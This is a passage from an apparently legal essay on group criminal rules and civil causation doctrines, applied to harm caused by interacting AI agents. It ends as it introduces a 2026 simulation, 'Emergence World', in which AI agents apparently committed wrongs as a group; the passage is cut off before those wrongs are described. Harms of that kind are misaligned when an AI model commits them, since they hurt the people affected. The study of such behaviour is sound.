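The trial court had tried to limit this rule, reasoning that the second attack must at least have made the bleeding worse, so the customer had contributed to the death in any case. Since somebody was already responsible for the death, the court saw no need for Article 207 and convicted the two staff only of causing injury. Maeda (2016), in a commentary on the ruling for Westlaw Japan, explains that the appeal court disagreed because the trial court had not addressed who first caused the bleeding, and its approach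 would have left nobody responsible for that. The Supreme Court agreed that Article 207 could apply and let the case go back for a new examination of whether two attacks so far apart belonged to the same occasion.

Extending Article 207 to deaths is controversial because the article mentions only injury. Hyun, in an article on the requirements of Article 207, notes that scholars have long disputed the extension, although the Supreme Court accepted it as early as 1951. The extension exposes defendants to longer sentences, since causing an injury carries up to fifteen years in prison, while causing an injury that leads to death carries three to twenty.

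In 2020 the Supreme Court limited Article 207 to injuries that the defendant's own violence could have caused. Two men had burst into a flat and attacked someone, and the defendant joined them about five minutes later. The victim's injuries included a broken rib and a cut lip, and nobody could tell whether he had suffered these two before or after the defendant joined in. The defendant's violence could have broken the rib but could not have cut the lip. Sakashita (2021), in the *Tohoku Law Review*, reports that the court held him responsible under Article 207 for the rib but not for the lip, despite his agreement with the others.

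Because of this limit, the rule fits the stabbing outside the bar poorly. Ben's kicks and Dan's punches could not have caused a stab wound, so Article 207 would not make either man responsible for it. The rule fits much better when someone dies of a head injury after several people hit the victim's head and any of them could have caused the damage. Article 207 fits the vans poorly too, because it concerns acts that were each dangerous enough to cause the harm, and neither agent's step was.

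### Felony murder and the merger rule

Many American states have a felony murder rule. If someone dies during certain serious crimes, usually including robbery, burglary, arson, rape and kidnapping, the people who committed the crime together can be guilty of murder. In the traditional version, the prosecution only has to prove the mental element of the underlying crime. If a robber's gun goes off by accident and kills someone, both the robber and the accomplice keeping watch outside are guilty of murder.

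Parliament abolished the English felony murder rule in 1957. Weinberg (2018), in *Extended Joint Criminal Enterprise*, remarks that the armed men in *Chan Wing-Siu* might also have been liable for murder under such a rule, had one applied. Their plan to rob the flat would have been enough, without the court having to ask what each of them foresaw about the knives.

The rule still requires a causal link between the crime and the death, and most states also require the killer to be one of the criminals. But some have convicted robbers of murder after a police officer or the robbery victim fatally shot somebody, on the ground that the robbery set off the shooting.

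In many states, the merger rule prevents prosecutors from using the assault in a fatal brawl as the underlying crime for felony murder. Almost every violent killing begins with an assault, so if assault were enough, prosecutors would hardly ever need to prove the mental element of murder. In *People v. Ireland* (1969), a man had shot his wife, and the judge told the jury that it could convict him of murder on the basis of his assault with a deadly weapon. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that the assault was an integral part of the killing and could not also serve as a separate crime that made it murder.

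In a state with the merger rule, felony murder would not apply to the five attackers if they had only wanted to beat the man, but if four of them had also wanted his wallet, all four, including Dan, could be guilty of murder. This distinction is odd because the robbery makes the attack worse but is not evidence of whether Dan expected a death.

Other states allow some assaults to serve as the underlying crime. In Georgia in 2020, three white men in pickup trucks chased Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running, and one of them shot him dead. Another of the men, William Bryan, was unarmed. He had joined the chase in his own truck and filmed the shooting. In 2021 the jury acquitted Bryan of malice murder, which requires an intention to kill or an equivalent state of mind, but convicted him of felony murder, based partly on an aggravated assault with his truck. He received a life sentence.

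### Natural and probable consequences

Under another American rule, an accessory to one crime is also guilty of any further crime by the principal that was a "natural and probable consequence" of the first. The accessory is liable for the further crime if a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen it, even if he did not. This makes the rule harsher than the foresight rule that *Jogee* abolished in England. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has proposed a version of the American rule for people who build or use AI systems.

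In *People v. Medina* (2009), members of a California gang challenged a man outside a house, and several of them fought him with their fists. As he drove away, one gang member shot him dead. California's Supreme Court applied the rule to uphold the murder convictions of two others who had taken part only in the fist fight. It considered a shooting a reasonably foreseeable result of that assault, given how gangs in the area behaved.

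The merger rule prevented prosecutors from basing a felony murder charge on the assault, but they could still argue that murder was a natural consequence of helping with the assault. Before 2019, a California jury could have found Dan guilty of murder for two punches if it thought a reasonable person would have expected someone to go much further.

In *People v. Chiu* (2014), which also arose from a fight between groups, the same court began to narrow the rule. It held that a helper could no longer be guilty of first-degree murder in this way, because what a reasonable person would foresee has too little to do with the principal's decision to plan a killing. A helper could still be guilty of second-degree murder, which carries a sentence of fifteen years to life.

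### Senate Bill 1437

California's legislature went much further in 2018 when it passed Senate Bill 1437, which took effect in January 2019. Courts may no longer infer malice, the mental element for murder, merely from a person's participation in a crime. In *People v. Gentile* (2020), the state's Supreme Court confirmed that the law ended murder liability under the natural and probable consequences rule.

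The legislature kept felony murder but narrowed it. It now applies only to crimes on a statutory list, which does not include ordinary assault. A participant in one of those crimes is guilty of murder if he was the actual killer, if he intended to kill and helped the killer, or if he was a major participant who acted with reckless indifference to human life. The older, wider rule still applies if the defendant knew, or should have known, that the victim was a police officer on duty.

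The phrase "reckless indifference" comes from death penalty law. In *Enmund v. Florida* (1982), the United States Supreme Court barred the execution of a getaway driver who had neither killed nor intended to kill. Five years later, in *Tison v. Arizona*, it allowed the death penalty for major participants who showed reckless indifference to life. California made this minimum standard for execution a condition of guilt.

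The standard has proved hard to meet. In *In re Scoggins* (2020), Scoggins felt cheated over the sale of some televisions and sent friends to beat up the seller and take the money back. One of them shot and killed the seller while Scoggins waited nearby. The California Supreme Court found too little evidence of reckless indifference, because he had planned an unarmed beating and there was no proof that he knew about a gun.

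Senate Bill 1437 also lets prisoners ask a court to cancel a murder conviction that depended on the former rules and to resentence them. Senate Bill 775 (2021) extended this right to certain people convicted of attempted murder or manslaughter. England, by contrast, left most old convictions in place after *Jogee*.

### The five attackers under each rule

In the table, the actions and intentions of Adam, Ben, Carl, Dan and Evan are the same as in the earlier example, except where a row changes the facts. In the Japanese row, they attacked without any agreement, Adam used his fists instead of a knife, and the man died of a head injury that any one of three attackers could have caused.

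| Rule | Causation | Intention | Joining in | Who is liable | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 231, Germany | The attack as a whole caused the death | To take part in the attack | Any active part, including encouragement | Adam, Ben, Carl and Dan | Three years |
| Article 207, Japan, for a death | The defendant's own violence could have caused the fatal injury, and he cannot prove that it did not | To assault the victim | An assault on the same occasion, with no agreement | Adam, Ben and Dan | Twenty years |
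| Traditional felony murder | The death resulted from the underlying crime | To commit or help with that crime | Taking part in that crime | Nobody for a beating if merger applies; all but Evan if the others were robbing the man | Life, or death in some states |
| California felony murder since 2019 | The death resulted from a listed crime | To commit that crime; non-killers also need intent to kill or reckless indifference to life | A major part, unless the helper intended to kill | Nobody for a beating; in a robbery, Adam, perhaps Ben and Carl, but probably not Dan | Death, in the gravest cases |
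| Natural and probable consequences, California from 2014 to 2018 | The principal caused the death | To help with the first crime, such as assault | Help or encouragement | Ben, Carl and Dan, if Adam's crime was reasonably foreseeable | Life |

Evan avoids liability under every rule, but only if the court accepts that he was trying to stop the fight. Carl's shouting is enough to make him liable under German law, but Article 207 of the Japanese code does not apply to him because nothing he did could have caused the head injury. He might instead be guilty under that code of inciting an injury at the scene, which carries a maximum sentence of one year.

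### Is joining in enough?

The best argument for these rules is that joining a group attack is dangerous whatever the newcomer intends. He adds to the attack's force, makes it harder for the victim to escape, and cannot control what the others do. The Supreme Court of Japan justified Article 207 by the difficulty of proving who did what in a group attack. It seems wrong for attackers to benefit from confusion they helped to create. Patrick Keane, a judge on Australia's highest court, took a similar view of people who accept the risk that a companion will commit a further crime. In a passage that Dyson quotes, he wrote that only "the criminal elite" would consider them less culpable than the companion who commits it.

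The objection to these rules is that they can punish people for a death they neither caused nor could have expected. The problem is especially clear under Article 207. If three men attacked separately and a single blow was fatal, convicting all three of causing the death means that two of the convictions are certainly wrong about who caused it. Defendants can avoid liability for the death by proving they did not cause it, but they are likely to lack the same evidence that the prosecution lacks. Sakashita reports that some scholars would use the rule only when nobody else could be held responsible for the injury, because it is an exception to the principle that a defendant gets the benefit of the doubt. The Supreme Court rejected that limit in 2020.

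Section 231 is easier to defend against the objection. Universität Bielefeld's *Strafbarkeitsauschluss bei einer Beteiligung an einer Schlagerei*, a note on a 2024 judgment, explains that joining a brawl is already a wrong that deserves punishment. The legislature chose to punish it only when someone dies or suffers grave injury, so the condition exempts people whose brawls end without serious harm. Who is prosecuted still depends on luck, but a three-year maximum is defensible as a penalty for joining in. A life sentence for felony murder is much harder to defend on that ground, because robbery already has its own penalty and the additional punishment is for the death.

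All these rules still require some mental element. A German prosecutor must prove an intention to take part in the fight, and a Japanese prosecutor must prove an intentional assault. The traditional American rules require an intention to commit the underlying crime or to help with the initial crime. They do not require a mental element relating to the death, although California has now restored one for most people who did not do the killing themselves. Nobody at X, Y or Z intended to take part in a fight, a robbery or any other crime, so none of these rules would make anyone there guilty of an offence over the spoiled medicines.

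## How do civil courts make several people pay when nobody can tell whose act did the harm?

Someone who sues in negligence does not have to prove what anyone at X, Y or Z intended, but must still prove who caused the loss. Civil courts have five rules that can help when several people may have caused it. One of them, concerted action, resembles joint enterprise. The other four do not require a common purpose, so they are more promising for claims against firms whose AI agents met by chance.

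### A problem the Romans knew

Almost two thousand years ago, Roman lawyers discussed which attacker had to pay when several people beat a slave to death and nobody knew which of them had killed the slave. The payment went to the slave's owner because Roman law treated slaves as property. Under a statute called the *lex Aquilia*, anyone who wrongfully killed another person's slave owed the slave's highest value in the past year.

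In Digest 9.2.11, part of the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, the jurist Ulpian discusses a slave killed when several people attacked him. If it is clear whose blow killed the slave, that attacker is liable for the killing. Otherwise, Ulpian reports, the earlier jurist Julian held all the attackers liable. Each owed the full amount, even if another had already paid, because the payment was a penalty. Modern victims, by contrast, can recover their loss only once.

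In Digest 9.2.51, Julian discusses a slave who is mortally wounded by one man but dies sooner because a second man strikes him. Julian held both men liable for the killing. He conceded that this might look absurd, but thought it far more absurd to let both go or to pick one of them to hold liable. He compared them to thieves who carry off a beam too heavy for any one of them to carry alone. A clever arguer could say that no single thief took the beam, yet the law held them all liable for the theft. Another jurist, Celsus, would have held the first man liable only for wounding.

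In Ulpian's example, one unknown person did all the harm, while the thieves could do their harm only by acting together. Modern courts apply different rules to these two situations, and lawyers who confuse the two tend to lose their cases.

### Concerted action

If the dead man's family sued Carl, who blocked the victim's way out, they would not have to show that he struck a blow. Under section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, a person is liable for harm done by someone else if he committed a wrong together with the other person or as part of a common plan, if he knew the other was breaching a duty and gave him substantial help or encouragement, or if he gave substantial help towards a wrongful result and his own conduct was itself a breach of duty to the victim.

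The leading case on substantial help is *Halberstam v. Welch*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1983. Bernard Welch, a professional burglar, killed a doctor who came home and found him in the house. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there, but she had done the paperwork for selling his stolen goods. She said she knew nothing about the burglaries, but the court did not believe her and held her liable for the doctor's death. She did not need to know that Welch would kill anyone, because violence was a foreseeable result of the burglaries she helped him profit from. This reasoning is close to the natural and probable consequences rule that California has abolished for murder. It is easier to defend in a civil case, where the defendant faces a debt instead of a life sentence.

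Providing routine services to a wrongdoer does not by itself make a company liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a terrorism statute that Congress had based on *Halberstam*. The companies knew that the group used their platforms, and their algorithms recommended its posts, but the algorithms treated all content alike. The United States Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack. A firm that merely lets its AI agent accept work from strangers could make a similar argument.

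English law is at least as strict. The help must further a common design and be more than trivial. In *Fish & Fish v Sea Shepherd UK* (2015), activists had cut open a fish farm's cages in the Mediterranean. A British charity had raised £1,730 for their campaign, but the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that this was too little to make the charity liable.

A victim who relies on concerted action does not have to sue everyone involved, and each person liable owes the whole loss. But X, Y and Z had no common plan, and none knew that another was doing anything wrong.

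### Two hunters and one pellet

On 20 November 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with Harold Tice and Ernest Simonson. Summers walked uphill, and the other two knew where he was. Tice flushed a bird, which flew up between them and Summers. Both men fired at it in Summers's direction, from 75 yards away from him. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. Tice and Simonson were using the same kind of gun and the same size of shot, so nobody could tell whose pellets had hit him.

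The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and only one gun could have fired the pellet that caused it. If each man fired once, and no other evidence points to either, the chance of having fired that pellet is one half for each man. The civil standard requires more than one half, so Summers would lose against both, even though one of them certainly shot him. If Tice had fired twice and Simonson once, the chance that Tice was responsible would have been two thirds. An ordinary court might then have made Tice pay for everything and Simonson for nothing, though both had been careless.

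Some earlier courts had solved this problem by treating hunters in the same party as if they were acting in concert. In the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948), Justice Carter thought this strained the idea of concert and shifted the burden of proof instead. Because both hunters had wronged Summers and together had left him having to show which of them hit him, each had to prove that he was not the one. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

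Carter's main reason was fairness, because if one wrongdoer could escape in this way, so could the other, and the victim would get nothing. He added that defendants usually have better evidence of what happened. That reason was weak in this case, since Tice and Simonson knew no more than Summers about whose pellet it was. It fits better in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), which he cited, where a patient was injured while unconscious on an operating table, surrounded by people who could explain what they had done. A firm that holds its agent's logs is closer to the surgeon's position than to the hunters', because the logs can help it explain what the agent did.

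FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary* explains that the rule applies only if the claimant shows that no third person could have caused the injury. Both defendants must also have been negligent. If Simonson had fired carefully and only Tice had been careless, the pellet might have come from an innocent man's gun, and there would be no good reason to make either man prove that he did not cause the injury. The rule also becomes harsher as the group grows. With two hunters, each has a 50% chance of paying for an injury he did not cause, and with ten, the chance would be 90%.

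The Supreme Court of Canada considered a very similar accident in *Cook v. Lewis* (1951). On the opening day of the 1948 grouse season in British Columbia, bird-shot hit Robert Lewis in the face. David Cook and another member of his party had fired at almost the same moment, though at different birds. The jury decided that one of them had shot Lewis but could not say which, and found that neither had been negligent. The court considered the finding on negligence unreasonable and upheld an order for a new trial.

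The men had agreed to share whatever they shot, but most of the judges did not think that hunting together made them jointly responsible for each other's carelessness. Justice Rand instead justified shifting the burden of proof on the ground that a man who fires carelessly at the same moment as someone else damages the victim's ability to prove his case, whether or not his own shot hits anyone. By this reasoning, even the hunter who missed wronged the victim. The argument is weaker when the other shot was a coincidence that he could not have expected.

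Section 830 of the German Civil Code makes each person who takes part in a jointly committed wrong responsible for the harm it causes, along with instigators and helpers. It also makes each of several participants responsible when it is impossible to establish whose act caused the harm. This second rule does not require a common plan, but each participant must have done something that would make him liable if it had caused the harm, and one of them must in fact have caused it. The rule does not apply if the victim might have injured himself.

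Germany's section 830 also does not apply when one person is already liable for all the harm. Suppose a driver knocks down a pedestrian and a second car then runs over him. If the first driver is liable for all the injuries because he left the pedestrian lying in the road, the pedestrian cannot use section 830 against the second driver merely because either car might have broken his leg. Japan's Supreme Court rejected a similar limit on the country's criminal rule for untraceable injuries, so the German civil rule is narrower in this respect than the Japanese criminal rule.

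### Increasing the risk

Alternative liability works well when there are two suspects, but a worker who breathed in asbestos throughout a career may have had many employers, some of which no longer exist. Asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs and typically appears decades after exposure. Doctors cannot tell whose fibres caused it. If three employers exposed a worker to equal amounts, the chance that a given employer's fibres caused the cancer may be no more than a third.

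In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords decided that such a worker could succeed by proving that an employer's breach of duty had materially increased the risk of the disease. He did not have to sue every employer. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the judges extended the rule to a man who had also exposed himself to asbestos while self-employed. The rule can therefore apply even if nobody else was at fault for some of the possible causes, unlike the rule in *Summers*.

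The judges in *Barker* made each employer pay only for its share of the risk. An employer responsible for a third of the exposure would owe a third of the damages, and the victim could not recover the shares of employers that had gone out of business. Parliament objected and within three months passed the Compensation Act 2006, which made each employer liable for the whole loss in mesothelioma cases.

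In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the English Court of Appeal applied the risk rule to lung cancer. *Material Contribution, in fact… where do we stand?*, a talk by the Scottish barristers Murray and Crawford, therefore goes slightly too far in describing the rule as confined to mesothelioma. The employers in *Heneghan* were responsible for about 35% of the dead man's exposure to asbestos and paid about 35% of the damages. But the courts have kept the rule narrow. In *Kerr v Midlothian Council*, a Scottish judge refused to apply it when nobody had established that asbestos caused the claimant's illness.

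Claimants tried more recently to extend *Fairchild* to Covid-19. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* describes 23 claims over people who died after catching the disease in care homes, all of which the High Court threw out before trial in 2026. The claimants said that poor precautions had increased the amount of virus in the homes, but the virus was everywhere at the time and they could not show where any particular infection had come from. The court would not accept an increased risk as a substitute for that proof. This is a bad sign for claimants who hope to use *Fairchild* when they cannot explain an AI system's output, although Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers such an extension possible.

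### Contributing to a single harm

The fourth rule, material contribution, is the modern version of Julian's reasoning about the beam. In *Duke of Buccleuch v Cowan* (1866), a Scottish landowner complained that six paper mills were polluting his stretch of the River North Esk. Each mill could reply that the other five would have ruined the water anyway. If the court had applied the but-for test to each mill separately, it might have cleared all six. Instead, it held that every mill that had materially contributed to the pollution was liable.

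British courts then largely neglected this idea until *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), another Scottish case. Mr Wardlaw worked in the dressing shop of a steel foundry in Leith and developed a lung disease from silica dust. His employer was at fault for the dust from the swing grinders but not for the rest, which came from pneumatic hammers. The House of Lords held that he had to prove only that the grinder dust had made a material contribution to the disease, not that he would have stayed healthy without it. Lord Reid counted any contribution as material unless it was too small to matter in law.

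Wardlaw's case differs from Fairchild's because all the dust Wardlaw breathed in acted together to damage his lungs. Murray and Crawford say that for material contribution, the causes must be cumulative, not alternative. The hunters' shots were alternatives, since only one gun could have fired the pellet that hit Summers's eye. Material contribution would not have helped Summers, because a shot that missed his eye contributed nothing to that injury.

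How much a contributor owes depends on whether the harm can be divided. Some lung diseases get worse with every exposure, so a court can make each employer pay for the part it caused. Other harms cannot be divided. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), a man with Parkinson's disease blamed a solvent he had used at work. According to the law reporter ICLR's summary, the Court of Appeal concluded that anyone who materially contributes to an indivisible injury is liable for all of it. Holmes still lost, because the evidence showed only that the solvent was a risk factor for the disease in general.

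Lord Justice Stuart-Smith explained the gap in Holmes's evidence with a simplified model. Suppose a person has 100 units of the relevant brain cells and becomes ill when 70 of them are gone. If the solvent destroyed 35 of those 70, a court would readily find a material contribution. If it destroyed only one, the answer would be less obvious. But in Holmes's case nobody could say whether the solvent had destroyed all 70, none or some number in between.

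*A Source of Material Confusion* (2025), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, argues that *Holmes* may have made the rule too generous. In the lung cancer case, employers that had only increased the risk paid for their share of it. If a claimant can describe the same kind of uncertainty as a material contribution to an indivisible disease, he may recover everything from one defendant. The Court of Appeal saw this danger and left open how full liability should work when several wrongdoers contribute to one indivisible injury, which is the situation several firms with interacting AI agents would be in.

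### The Supreme Court's bus

Until recently, English courts used material contribution mainly for industrial diseases and medical negligence. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) report the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that the Supreme Court has now endorsed the approach more generally, but neither names the case. The case is probably a dispute over insurance for businesses that closed during the pandemic.

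The policies covered losses that followed cases of Covid-19 within a certain distance of the business, often 25 miles. The insurers argued that the local cases had caused nothing, because the government would have imposed the same national restrictions without them. By that reasoning, no group of local cases anywhere in the country had caused the restrictions. Hamblen and Leggatt (2021), in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd*, rejected the argument using an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody's push destroyed the bus. Hamblen and Leggatt also gave the example of polluters of a river.

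They also changed the facts of *Cook v. Lewis* to show a different weakness in the but-for test. In their version, both hunters hit the victim at once and either bullet would have killed him, so each hunter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. The test gives the wrong answer even though the court knows everything that happened, whereas in the real cases the court did not know whose shot had hit.

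It is uncertain how far this decision extends the rule. Hamblen and Leggatt were interpreting insurance contracts. They stressed that fault was irrelevant and that the answer depended on which risks the insurers had agreed to cover. Their reasoning about causation is persuasive, but it does not settle who is liable in negligence. The Court of Appeal has since been careful with the rule. LexisNexis reports that in *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025) it told judges to try the but-for test first, and to turn to material contribution only if that test cannot decide the case.

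The rule's conditions have also changed. Mandagere describes the taskforce's version as applying only when there are several wrongdoers and the damage would not have happened without their combined acts. *Bonnington* involved one wrongdoer, and some of the dust was not caused by any wrongdoing. A court that took the newer wording literally might reject a claim like Wardlaw's.

The agents' steps in the van example pass the but-for test, so the owner of the medicines would not need this rule to connect those steps to the loss. He would need it if twenty firms' agents had each plugged in two vans and any fifteen of them would have been enough to overload the street.

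### Market shares

The fifth rule comes from the case of Judith Sindell, who developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage. About two hundred companies had made DES, often to the same formula, and decades later Sindell could not find out which of them had made her mother's pills.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court decided that the older rules could not help Sindell. The companies had copied one another's methods of testing and marketing the drug, but copying did not amount to an agreement, so there was no concerted action. Alternative liability failed because only five of the two hundred companies were still defendants, and quite possibly none of the five had made the pills. The court then created a new rule by four votes to three. If Sindell sued companies that together had supplied a substantial share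 of the market, each would owe a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

Any single verdict under this rule is probably wrong about who did the harm, but over many cases the errors should roughly cancel out. A company that made 20% of the pills presumably caused about 20% of the injuries. If it pays 20% of every victim's damages, it pays about as much in total as it would if each victim had identified the company that made her pills. California confirmed in 1988 that companies owe no more than their own shares, so a victim who sues makers of 90% of the pills recovers 90% of her loss.

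In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court went further, using shares of the national market and holding a company liable even if it proved that it had not made the pills in question. Courts in some other states, including Illinois and Iowa, rejected market-share liability because it makes companies pay without proof that they hurt the claimant.

Dividing liability by market share works only if the products are interchangeable. If one company's pills had been twice as dangerous as another's, its market share would have understated the harm it caused. For the same reason, market share would be a poor measure of the harm done by AI agents unless they all ran on the same model and did the same job.

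| Rule | Is an agreement necessary? | Who must be at fault? | Must all possible wrongdoers be in court? | What does each defendant owe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerted action | Yes, or substantial help | Every defendant | No | The whole loss |
| Alternative liability | No | Everyone who may have caused the harm | Both were in *Summers*; in Germany the victim can sue just one | The whole loss |
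| Material increase in risk | No | The defendant, but not every other source of the risk | No | The whole loss for mesothelioma, otherwise a share |
| Material contribution | No | The defendant in *Bonnington*; all contributors in the taskforce's version | No | The whole of an indivisible harm, or the part it caused |
| Market-share liability | No | Every maker sued | No, but makers of a substantial share must be | Its market share |

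### Who ends up paying?

Suppose the court awarded Summers $10,000. Tice and Simonson were jointly and severally liable, so Summers could demand all of it from either man or some from each, as long as he did not collect more than $10,000 in total. He would naturally start with whoever had money or insurance.

If Tice paid everything, he would want $5,000 back from Simonson. English judges once refused claims by one wrongdoer against another, as in *Merryweather v Nixan* (1799), so the victim's choice of defendant decided who bore the loss. Parliament changed this in 1935, and the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 now lets anyone liable for damage claim contribution from others liable for the same damage. The court divides the loss as it finds just and equitable given each party's responsibility, which would mean half each for two equally careless hunters.

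A party that pays for harm may be able to seek contribution from others responsible for it, even if the victim has not sued. BDW, a housebuilder, found structural defects in blocks of flats it had sold and paid for repairs, although the owners had not brought claims. It then sought contribution from its engineers, URS. The UK Supreme Court's 2025 *Press Summary* reports that URS lost its appeal on every ground, so BDW's contribution claim could proceed.

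Contribution is worth little if the other party has no money. If Simonson were bankrupt, Tice would pay the full $10,000 and get nothing back. Under several liability, Summers could collect only $5,000 from Tice and would lose the rest himself. The choice between the two systems therefore mostly determines who bears the loss when a wrongdoer cannot pay. When there are three wrongdoers and one cannot pay, section 426 of the German Civil Code divides the missing share between the other two. If each owed $3,000 and one was bankrupt, the other two would pay $4,500 each.

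A victim can also settle with one defendant and continue against the others. LexisNexis warns in its note on *Zgonec-Rozej* that the settling defendant will probably be absent from the trial, which may make it harder to obtain the evidence needed against the rest. This could matter in a dispute about several AI agents, where the first firm to settle may have the best logs.

Joint and several liability can make a party with little blame pay most of the damages when it is the only one worth suing. In 1971 Aloysia Wood was injured at Walt Disney World when her fiancé drove into the back of her car on a miniature racetrack. The jury found him 85% at fault, Wood 14% and Disney 1%. Disney still had to pay 86% of the damages, and Florida's Supreme Court upheld this in 1987.

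Critics had by then persuaded many state legislatures that the system encouraged victims to hunt for a "deep pocket", such as a large company or a city. Liability insurance had become expensive and hard to find in the mid-1980s, and businesses and local governments blamed the courts. Juries had also begun to give each party a percentage of the fault, as in Wood's case, which made it hard to explain why a company with 1% of the fault should pay 86% of the damages. Most states have now abolished or restricted joint and several liability. In 1986, California's voters passed Proposition 51, which makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering but leaves each liable for all the financial loss. Florida restricted joint and several liability the same year and in 2006 abolished most of what was left.

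The critics are right about cases like Wood's, in which the victim was more to blame than the company that paid. Their argument is weaker when the victim did nothing wrong. Percentages of fault divide blame among the wrongdoers, but a party with a small percentage may still have been a but-for cause of the entire injury. Under several liability, that party owes only its own share, so if another wrongdoer is bankrupt, the blameless victim bears the loss.

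Some states that generally limit defendants to their own shares of the damages make an exception for people who acted in concert. Arizona, for example, makes defendants who knowingly agreed to commit an intentional wrong liable for one another's shares. An agreement can therefore matter even where the victim does not need one to prove causation. Without one, the victim of several careless firms may have to collect from each separately, and will then lose the share of any firm that has gone bankrupt.

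## What harm do interacting AI agents cause, and can it be traced to one of them?

The civil rules can help a victim who cannot prove whose act did the harm, but the victim still has to explain how the harm happened. When AI agents are involved, most of that explanation has to come from records of their messages and actions. An investigator should look for different things in those records depending on how the agents were connected. One agent may have handed work to another, repeated another's mistake, reacted to a rival, or worked with others towards the same result.

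### Handing work on

The van example is a chain of delegation. In many such chains, an orchestrator agent splits up a task and gives the parts to other agents. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the orchestrator has authority over the task but can see little of how the other agents reach their results. The agent that does the work controls what happens but lacks the wider context. X's agent could have called off the charging, but it did not receive the charger setting. Z's agent chose that setting without information about the other loads on the street's supply.

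In a human organisation, the chain of command usually determines who is responsible for a decision. Agents from different firms have no shared chain of command, so the blame may fall on whichever person is easiest to find. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human operator who is blamed for a failure he could not have prevented. An engineer on night duty at Z could be blamed in this way if his was the only human name in the records.

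The fault in a chain can lie in an instruction or in the way an agent carries it out. Suppose the user had told X's agent to stay within the street's power limit, but X's agent left the limit out of its message to Y's agent. Y's and Z's agents would have followed their instructions correctly, and the mistake would be in the message X's agent sent. If that message had included the limit and Y's agent had scheduled all forty vans anyway, Y's agent would have made the mistake. The street would lose power in both cases, and only the message between the two agents would show which one was at fault.

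### Repeating a mistake

A single error can also spread through agents that otherwise work properly. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from a team of agents that had to count the films in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking that put *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead of *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the team gave five as its final answer, when the correct answer was six.

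A wrong count of films is harmless, but the same sequence could cause serious harm if the table listed drug doses. The step that causes the harm may also look like the mistake, even though the agent that took it correctly used the information it had. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes how a local error can set off a cascade of failures that hides the original cause.

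However, not every later agent is blameless. A later agent would have caught the error if it had checked the count against the original table. Whether its developer should have built in such a check depends on the stakes. A reasonable developer would be more careful with drug doses than with films.

### Reacting to a rival

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher one passed $23 million before someone intervened. Either rule would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price.

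The same kind of feedback did much more damage in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 that afternoon, when traders were already nervous, a large investor started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster.

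Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 of these contracts, about half of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The price had fallen by more than 5% in under five minutes when an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, which was long enough for buyers to return. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares. Some traded at a penny and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

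These programs followed fixed rules and were much simpler than today's AI agents, but they show how hard it is to pick out one culprit. Without the selling program, the crash would probably not have happened when it did. But the same investor had earlier sold as many contracts without a crash, using a mixture of methods that took more than five hours instead of about twenty minutes. The economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell.

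Five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with "spoofing", which means placing large orders intending to cancel them. The authorities said that his orders had contributed to the imbalance in the market that day. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but neither offence required proof that he had caused the crash. The regulators had detailed trading records and spent almost five months on their report, but did not identify him in it.

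### Acting together

The best-documented example of AI agents committing wrongs in a group comes from a 2026 simulation, so none of the harm was real. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Emergence AI, built five copies of a virtual town and ran ten agents in each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Every town had the same roles, rules, tools and starting resources.

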